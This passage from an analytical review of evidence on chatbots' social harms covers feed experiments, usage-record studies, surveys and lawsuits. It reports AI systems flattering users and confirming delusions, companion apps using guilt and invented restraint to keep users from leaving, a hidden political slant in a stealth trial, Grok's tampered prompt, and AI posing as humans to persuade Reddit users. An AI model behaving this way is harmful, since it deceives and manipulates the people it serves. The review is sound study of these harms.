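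Five days is also a short time in which to study friendship. Akbulut and colleagues describe longer-running work in which Kirk and colleagues found that access to earlier conversations had no detectable effect on users' social and emotional health, but made users more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool. Ibrahim and colleagues found that, over time, sycophantic AI made contact with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying. This warning is more specific than the correlation with heavy use, because it concerns a chatbot behavior that developers can change.

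### Experiments on feeds

Experiments on feeds have involved far more people than trials of chatbots. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock's *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) describes how Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Some users saw fewer posts containing positive words and others saw fewer containing negative words, while control groups had posts removed at random. Users who saw fewer positive posts used only about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. Facebook relied on its general data policy and did not ask these users for specific consent. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern.

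Later studies asked users for consent. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on a series of experiments with Facebook and Instagram users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen users had a feed with the newest posts first for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, including polarisation, did not change detectably.

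Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the content users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes. Allcott and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, paid some users to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote and also found little or no effect on polarisation or turnout.

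These results do not show that the feeds had no political effect. Most participants had used the platforms for years, and three months with a different feed may not undo the effects of that use. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made emergency changes to its standard feed around the election to limit misinformation. The control group in the study of newest-first feeds may therefore have seen less misinformation than usual.

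In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment without the platform's help. They gave 1,256 volunteers a browser extension that rearranged their feeds on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and the extension moved them up or down. After ten days, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who had seen more felt about 2 points colder.

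The difference from the 2020 results may come from what each experiment changed. Switching to a newest-first feed removed some uncivil posts but added political and untrustworthy ones, so the effects could have cancelled out. The browser extension affected only one kind of post. Its experiment lasted ten days, which is too short to show whether the change in feeling would last, and the extension worked only in browsers on computers, while many people read X on their phones.

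*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a 2026 study by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, suggests that the direction of the switch matters too. It randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a personalised or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the newest-first feed to the personalised one adopted more conservative positions on several issues, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, while those who moved the other way showed no comparable change. The personalised feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following these accounts after switching to the newest-first feed. An experiment that only switches personalisation off, as the Meta study did, can therefore miss effects the feed has already had.

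### When one user's feed affects another's

Groups in a trial can influence each other, as they do when users share posts from a new feed. Statisticians call this interference. It was almost certain in the Facebook experiment of 2012, because if people who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote fewer themselves, their friends in the control group would have had fewer to read.

A simple model shows what a trial can miss. Suppose that a calmer feed makes its user *a* points warmer towards the other party. The user also reads posts by friends, and if all those friends had the calmer feed, their milder posts would add another *b* points. With *p* as the share of friends who have it, the change is

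with the calmer feed: a + b × p

with the old feed: b × p

If the platform assigns feeds at random, *p* is about the same in both groups, so the difference between them is *a*. Giving everyone the calmer feed would have an effect of *a* + *b*. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, the trial would measure an effect of 2 points, but the full change would produce 3. With more participants, the trial would give a more precise estimate of *a* but still leave out *b*.

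Interference can also make a change look more powerful than it is. Suppose every video creator on a platform gets 100 views, and the platform promotes half of them in a trial. The promoted creators rise to 120 views and the others fall to 80, because viewers have limited time. The difference between the two groups is 40 views, but if the platform promoted everyone, each creator would be back at 100.

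One group can also affect the other through training, because a recommendation program usually learns from everyone's clicks. If the group with a new feed starts clicking on different videos, the program may start showing those videos to the control group too. A company can prevent this by training a separate copy of the program on each group's data, but each copy then has less to learn from.

The participants in the 2020 studies and the X experiments were a tiny share of each platform's users, so one participant's treatment probably had little effect on the others. For the same reason, these studies could not measure what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed at once. Politicians and publishers write for the feed that most people have. They would have less reason to write hostile posts if those posts lost their reach everywhere, and that effect might be larger than any that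 researchers find by rearranging the feeds of 1,256 people.

Drawing the groups from separate communities, as Pappalardo and colleagues suggest, captures more of the influence between friends but costs precision, because people in the same community tend to resemble one another. For communities of *m* people whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the loss is a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 10,000 people in 100 communities of 100 and a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes within a community, clustering inflates the variance by a factor of 5.95, so the trial is only as precise as one with about 1,700 unconnected people. Some interference also remains, because friendships cross any community boundaries that researchers draw.

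Chatbot trials suffer less from this problem because each conversation is private. The 3,160 people in the stealth trial came from three states and few of them are likely to have known each other, so the control group probably heard little of what the chatbot had argued. But this also means the trial counted only the opinions of the people who used the chatbot. If one of them repeated its argument to a spouse and changed the spouse's mind, the results did not include that change.

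## Usage records, text collections and surveys

Most trials follow people who have agreed to be studied, and many pay them to keep using a chatbot. Companies' usage records cover far more people and show what they do of their own accord. Like other observational data, however, these records seldom establish what caused a pattern.

The conversations are private and too numerous for staff to read, so company researchers have a language model sort them into categories. The reliability of the totals depends on whose conversations they included, how they defined each category and how often the model misclassified a conversation.

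### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

Alongside their four-week trial, OpenAI and MIT studied ChatGPT's usage records. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations, mostly to find out who uses the chatbot for emotional support or company. They focused on people who talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage this kind of use. They compared a random sample of these voice users with heavy users, who had each been among the 1,000 most active on at least one day.

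A language model sorted the conversations in two stages. It first checked each one for five broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and dependence on the chatbot. If it found one, it then answered related questions from a list of 20, such as whether the user expressed affection or the chatbot used a pet name like "honey". If it found none, the researchers recorded "no" for the narrower questions without asking them. This made about 36 million classifications feasible, but when the first stage missed a theme, the related questions were also recorded as "no". Phang and colleagues tested each classifier on only a small set of examples and treat the results as a description of broad patterns.

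Emotional use was highly concentrated. Among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, most rarely or never triggered any given classifier. Only the top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average across the whole group would therefore describe almost none of them well.

That top tenth comes from an unusual group, so the result does not mean that one in ten ChatGPT users relies on it emotionally. The study gives no rate for all users, but even one in a thousand would be 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

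The researchers also invited users to fill in a survey. Among roughly 400 people with both survey answers and enough English conversations, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers detect something real. Over three months, most heavy users had emotional conversations as often as before or less often, but a small group had them more often. The records don't include events in users' lives, such as a divorce or a lost job, so Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot had caused the increase.

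### Conversations that may weaken a user's judgment

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for a different kind of harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three things that might leave users less in charge of their own lives:

- Reality distortion: the chatbot confirms a delusion, for example, or makes up information.
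- Value judgment distortion: the user hands moral questions over to the chatbot, such as whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion: the user lets the chatbot make personal decisions or write personal messages.

A small Claude model first removed conversations irrelevant to the three categories, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest in each category as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe reality distortion was more common than the other two at that level, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

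Such a low rate is sensitive to small errors. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about 750 of the 1,140 cases. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale this measure counts "moderate" as a match for "severe". The first model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which would lower the count. The figure of 76,000 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

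The ratings also concern what a conversation could do to someone, which is closer to process harm than to outcome harm. To find actual effects, the researchers looked for signs in the conversation, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% they found signs of regretted or uncharacteristic actions. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may not return to say so. This is likely unless the model misclassified too many ordinary remarks as regret.

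Chatbots mostly distorted users' view of reality by agreeing with them. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were stalking them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". The users typically brought up the belief themselves and kept asking Claude for more to support it. In another group, people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and when to send them, then came back for the next one. Some later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

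The risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Software conversations therefore lower the overall rate, and a company that quotes only that rate leaves out the higher risk in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

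In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those judged moderate or severe got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Cheng and colleagues had found the same pattern in their experiment on flattery, and here it appeared in ordinary use. This doesn't prove that people liked the distortion, since they may rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones. The share of troubling conversations in this set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any model.

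The study, like the experiment on flattery, does not compare the chatbot with a friend, whose advice the same classifier might also rate as severe. It also examined each conversation separately, so it could not track a person who relied a little more on Claude each week. Phang and colleagues followed individuals, but only the heaviest voice users.

### Questions about elections

A chatbot can most easily influence votes when people ask it about voting. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports how often they do. The company took 250,000 American conversations from one week, which Velez and colleagues date to 21–27 September. It used Claude, through its analysis tool Anthropic Insights, to answer a fixed set of questions about each conversation.

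| Subject of conversation | Share | Approximate number in the sample | Number per 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 | 575,000 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 | 51,000 |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 | 1,000 |
| Requests that broke the company's election rules | 0.002% | 5 | 200 |

The last two rows are based on about 25 and about five conversations, respectively. With five cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.0006% to 0.005%, even if Claude sorted every conversation correctly.

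A share of conversations is also easy to mistake for a share of people. If every user had 20 conversations that week and nobody had more than one about the election, the 0.51% of conversations about it would have come from about 10% of users.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics. More than 5% were about elections or voting, around ten times the share in a week in September. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters have little other information about those contests, so a slanted answer would be more likely to sway them there than in a Senate race.

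Two other sources report similar findings. On the chatbot service that Velez and colleagues built for their stealth trial, about 0.7% of conversations from August to late September concerned the midterms. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also finds that users mostly seek information and do so more often near elections. It relies on data that Anthropic released, however, so it is only a partial check on the company's own analysis.

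These counts support the argument that a hidden political instruction would have few chances to influence answers for most of the year. They do not measure whether Claude's answers changed anyone's vote. To measure that, researchers would have to compare voters who asked Claude with similar voters who did not. Similar voters would be hard to find, because people who look up judicial candidates are unlikely to resemble those who leave that part of the ballot blank.

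### Replies to "goodbye"

Outsiders can study some systems without a company's records by using them and recording what happens. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp did this for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), an audit of how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 conversations across six apps, chatting briefly and then saying goodbye each time.

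Five of the six used emotional tactics to delay the user, in an average of 37% of goodbyes. The researchers sorted the tactics into six types:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss, such as a secret or a photo
- acting hurt or neglected
- pressing the user to answer a question first
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- describing physical restraint

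De Freitas's later review gives an example of the last type, in which the character "grabbed your wrist, preventing you from leaving". The review mentions only the five apps that used such tactics. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

The audit alone could not show whether the tactics work, so the researchers ran follow-up experiments with about 3,300 American adults, randomly varying how a companion replied to a goodbye. Manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye, such as the number of messages sent, by up to 14 times. The baseline was very low, though, because most people leave soon after saying goodbye. For example, 14 times a five-second stay is 70 seconds. People stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed, and some wrote back to object.

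This randomised evidence is stronger than most of what the records provide, but the participants came from the general population and had only just started using the companion. De Freitas predicts that the tactics would keep attached users in the conversation longer, since they have more to lose by upsetting a companion, but this is untested. An outside audit also cannot establish why the apps produce these replies. A company may have asked for them, training may have rewarded long sessions, or the model may be imitating clingy characters in the fiction it was trained on.

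### Chatbot vocabulary in writing and speech

AI's influence on culture is easier to study because anyone can collect papers, press releases and podcasts. Text from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 also provides a baseline, since hardly anyone wrote with a chatbot then.

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) counted words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They borrowed a method from the study of epidemics, in which researchers subtract the number of deaths expected in a normal year from the actual total. Words such as "delves" and "underscores" became far more common in 2024 than earlier trends predicted. The researchers compared the share of abstracts containing at least one word from a list of such words with the share they would have expected. From the difference,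 they estimated that people had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

Vocabulary also changes when scientists study new subjects. The Covid-19 pandemic produced a burst of new words, but nearly all were about the disease. The 2024 words were mostly verbs and adjectives that suit any topic, so a change in research subjects does not easily explain them.

Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, treated each collection of texts as a mixture of human and AI writing. In simplified form, if α is the share of text that AI wrote or substantially changed,

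observed frequency = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text

If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 1.8% of the sentences in this year's press releases, then α, the estimated AI share of those releases, is (1.8 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 20%. Using many words, the researchers estimated that by late 2024 AI accounted for about 18% of the text in consumers' financial complaints and up to 24% in corporate press releases.

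Both methods assume that people's own vocabulary would otherwise have stayed much the same. If people pick up "delve" from chatbots and use it unaided, the formula counts their sentences as AI text. It can also miss AI text that someone has edited heavily.

There is some evidence that people pick up such words. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite human texts to identify words it uses more often than people do. They then searched for those words in transcripts of about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. "Delve", "meticulous" and several others became more common after ChatGPT's release. The researchers compared these words with others that had followed similar trends before the release, which helps to rule out a general drift towards formal speech.

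An academic may have read a talk from a script that ChatGPT polished, in which case the words are the chatbot's. Unscripted podcasts are better evidence that people's own speech has changed. But the researchers did not know which podcast speakers used ChatGPT, and someone who had never used it could have picked up "delve" from a colleague. That would still be an effect of AI on the population, but a study of individual users would miss it. The spread of a few fashionable words also does not show that what people think has changed.

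Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories and randomly gave some of them story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas more highly on average, which gave each writer a reason to accept the help, but those stories were also more alike.

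In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) had people write essays alone, with an early GPT-3 model, or with a version of it that OpenAI had refined using human feedback. Only the refined version made the essays significantly more alike. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the loss of variety came from the model's sentences. This fits the idea that training on ratings favours a narrow range of safe, popular phrasing.

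Because the researchers assigned the AI help, these two experiments separate AI's influence from other trends better than the word counts do. They support part of the Toronto group's claim about homogenisation, but only for single pieces of writing on set topics. In ordinary life, people bring chatbots different problems, use different products and compete to stand out, which could restore some variety. Researchers would need to compare people's arguments about the same issue over several years to find out whether public debate has narrowed, but the issue itself would change in that time.

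### Companionship and loneliness in surveys

Company records cover one product at a time and contain little about the rest of a person's life, so researchers have to ask people about their friends and family. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those who had used AI as a companion must also have had a close human friend.

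Other surveys give very different totals, partly because they ask different questions:

- 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, in a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media that De Freitas cites. About a third used one for social purposes, such as friendship or practising conversation, and 13% used one daily.
- 14% of American adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, in a 2026 Pew survey cited in JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science.
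- About a third of respondents in a UK survey had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year, according to the same report.

The 72% who have used a companion at least once include people who only tried one out of curiosity, so the figure is weak evidence of attachment. The survey figures also look high next to the company records, in which emotional use is rare. Both can be right, because someone who confides in a chatbot twice a month may also ask it about homework and recipes a hundred times.

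In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others. The researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives or whether something else explains both. A large gap can arise even if AI has no effect. For example, if 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely ones take up an AI friend compared with a quarter of the others, then 46% of users are lonely (150 of 325), compared with 22% of non-users (150 of 675).

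AI could even be reducing loneliness. If it ended the loneliness of 30 of those 150 users, 37% of users would still be lonely, compared with 22% of non-users. A newspaper could accurately report that people with AI friends are much lonelier, but if parents responded by taking the AI friends away, some of those users would be worse off.

A third factor might also cause both loneliness and chatbot use. In the survey, young people who had none of the kinds of friendship it covered were especially likely to have no trusted adult outside the family. Such isolation might make a teenager both feel lonely and turn to a chatbot. Researchers can adjust for such factors when they have measured them, but no questionnaire covers everything that makes a person lonely.

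Surveying the same people repeatedly helps to establish what came first. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an overview on an app maker's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later chatbot use. This pattern could mean that each increases the other. It could also reflect a slow change in people's lives, such as a marriage breaking down over a year, that first increases chatbot use in some people and loneliness in others.

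Sudden changes to a product allow a cleaner comparison because they affect users at the same time, while other events in users' lives happen on different days. When the company behind Replika removed the app's erotic role-play, De Freitas and colleagues compared users' Reddit posts from before and after. Posts became sadder, and more of them contained language associated with poor mental health. De Freitas reports that the reaction was stronger than the one to OpenAI's switch from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Given the timing, the update probably caused the distress. But people post on Reddit when they are upset, so the posts cannot be used to determine how many users felt this way, or whether the companion had made them better or worse off.

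### The shortage of causal evidence

The Virginia commission reviewed this research in August 2026, when the state's legislators were considering rules for chatbots. It found "little scientific evidence" of population-level causal links between chatbots' design features and emotional harm, which it attributed to the technology being new and to the difficulty of separating psychological, social and technical causes. The commission still considered the correlations and individual cases serious enough to justify legislation.

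The paper's conclusion about the evidence is fair. The experiments on goodbyes link a design feature to users staying longer, but nobody has followed the same people to find out whether they end up lonelier or sleep less. The company records cover a large population but have no comparison group. The surveys measure loneliness but don't record what the chatbot wrote.

These sources of evidence remain separate partly because different organisations hold them. The commission complains of a lack of independent testing and incident reporting. Anthropic itself says outside researchers face a poor choice between companies' published analyses, which often address the companies' own questions, and public collections of conversations, which overrepresent casual use. In 2026 the company let three outside institutions, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, choose their own questions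 and design their own studies of Claude's usage data. However, Anthropic selected the researchers from groups it already knew and trusted, and Claude still read the data for them.

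## Who answered for harm in known incidents and lawsuits

Company records can show how many troubling conversations took place, but not whether anyone had to answer for them. Incidents and lawsuits sometimes provide that information. For each one, we can ask who explained what happened, to whom, on what evidence, and with what consequence. In most of them, the public has only allegations and the company's own account. A small-claims case in Canada is an exception because an independent body considered evidence from both sides and made findings.

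### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline did not give the discount after travel, as a page linked from the chatbot's answer made clear. Moffatt applied within a week and later sent the airline a screenshot of the reply. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

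In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this defence in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it. He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

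Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees. The airline's failure to supply the contract terms it relied on counted against it. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure. Unlike a tribunal, a journalist who gets no reply can only report that the company did not respond.

The tribunal never learned why the chatbot was wrong. The airline did not explain what kind of program it was, and Rivers did not need to know or to identify an individual at fault, because the legal question was whether the company had taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. The decision does not bind other courts, and Moffatt's claim was unusually easy to prove, with a screenshot of the false statement and a receipt for the loss. Someone whose AI companion persuaded them to drop their friends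 would have a much harder time proving a claim.

### Two companies explain themselves

OpenAI withdrew its overly agreeable GPT-4o update without a court order. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, so it changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two statements on the episode.

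The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably favoured agreeable replies. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and outsiders cannot check it without the training records, but it fits the experiments in which people rated flattering replies higher.

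OpenAI also had warnings. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages it. Some expert testers said the new model "felt" slightly off. But none of the tests before launch measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for a company to release a model with goals so different from those the company wanted.

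OpenAI can't easily claim that nobody could have known. Unlike the maker of the lift in Matthias's example, it had a rule against the behaviour, testers who sensed a problem and the option of delaying the release.

OpenAI gave its account to the public, which could not question it or demand documents. The review contains no figures from the user trial, no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice, and no names of those who approved the launch. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block future launches over behaviour problems even when users like the model. It chose these consequences itself, so enforcement depends on the company.

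About two weeks later, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had its own incident and gave a much less detailed account of it. Its chatbot, Grok, replies publicly to users of the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then began a monologue about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

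The next day, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with users' messages, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised tighter checks and a 24-hour monitoring team, and said it was publishing Grok's prompts. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

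Grok had already written in a reply to a user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to an article on SpaceDaily. This is weak evidence, because chatbots can invent reasons for what they write. It also leaves open whether the instruction came from the company or from an employee breaking its rules. Musk had previously accused South African leaders of pushing for genocide of white people, but that does not establish who edited the prompt. Outsiders had less to examine because the company did not publish its investigation and Grok began deleting the replies after a backlash.

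People noticed the change within hours because it was clumsy. The chatbot in the eight-week stealth trial added a sentence or two of argument only where it fitted, and an equally restrained unauthorised change might have gone unnoticed for months. Published prompts help outsiders look for such changes, but they can't easily confirm that the published prompt is the one in use, and a prompt would not reveal a slant that came from training.

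### The covert experiment on Reddit

The Reddit experiment that Linch cites took place on r/changemyview, a discussion board where people post opinions for others to argue against. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI to post comments there under human identities. They posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025).

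The researchers also had a second model guess each user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. They falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

A university ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not legally binding. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The moderators say that the researchers switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee.

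The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. They apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it. They also said they had checked every comment for harm. The moderators complained to the university and informed the board's members in late April.

Several bodies then demanded answers, and the answers did not fit together well:

- The ethics committee's chair told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The university initially defended publication, because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish.
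- Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers.
- The university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, so responsibility lay with the researchers, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.
- Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she did not know whether the university or individual researchers had carried out the study, and so did not know whom to investigate.

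The problem of many hands arose here even though very few people were involved. The university knew who the researchers were but would not name them publicly, and the researchers said they had approved every comment. The learning system had done nothing they could not have foreseen. Responsibility was hard to assign because the ethics committee could advise but not forbid, and because the university treated the project as outside its control once an employee had left.

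In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains that researchers can do without consent only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method is available, and the knowledge is worth it. They must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have failed the risk condition, but concedes that a committee might not have foreseen this. She would also have required the moderators' permission, much as researchers need a school's permission to study its pupils.

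Some of the harm was to the board itself. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots. Such doubt affects even members who never read one of the 1,783 comments. Withholding the results also makes other scientists less likely to properly examine the draft's claim that the AI was three to six times as successful as humans at changing minds.

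### Suits over deaths and self-harm

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, in federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined to rule, at that stage, that a chatbot's output was protected speech. A judge at this point in a case assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling made no finding about what caused the boy's death.

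In January 2026, Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google. A settlement can compensate a family years before a verdict would, but no court then decides what happened, and the company's internal records may stay private. Character.AI had already announced, without a judgment requiring it, that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. That change protects far more children than a payment to one family.

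The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their son plan his suicide and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied that it had caused his death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. Both descriptions of the conversations could be accurate, because ChatGPT could have repeatedly directed him to seek help and still given him harmful replies. Even so, proof of a harmful reply would not establish that he would have lived without it.

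In another complaint, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy also sued, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the conversations were as alleged, causation may be easier to prove in the epilepsy case, because doctors know what stopping such a drug can do. Bipolar disorder can cause delusions without any chatbot, so a transcript of ChatGPT agreeing with them would not show how much it contributed.

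The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after bringing a dozen earlier ones, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old. California's courts have combined many of the earlier ones into a single coordinated proceeding. In November 2026 the families were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

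### The states and the Federal Trade Commission

Also on 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was manipulating users to keep them engaged and dependent. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

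OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the statement and notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. Fortune adds that all the alleged incidents may have happened before OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. The states doubt that the current product is any safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

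The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida's Attorney General filed that state's complaint on 1 June (Florida Attorney General, 2026). It also asks the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Texas sued later in October, Law360 reported in *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

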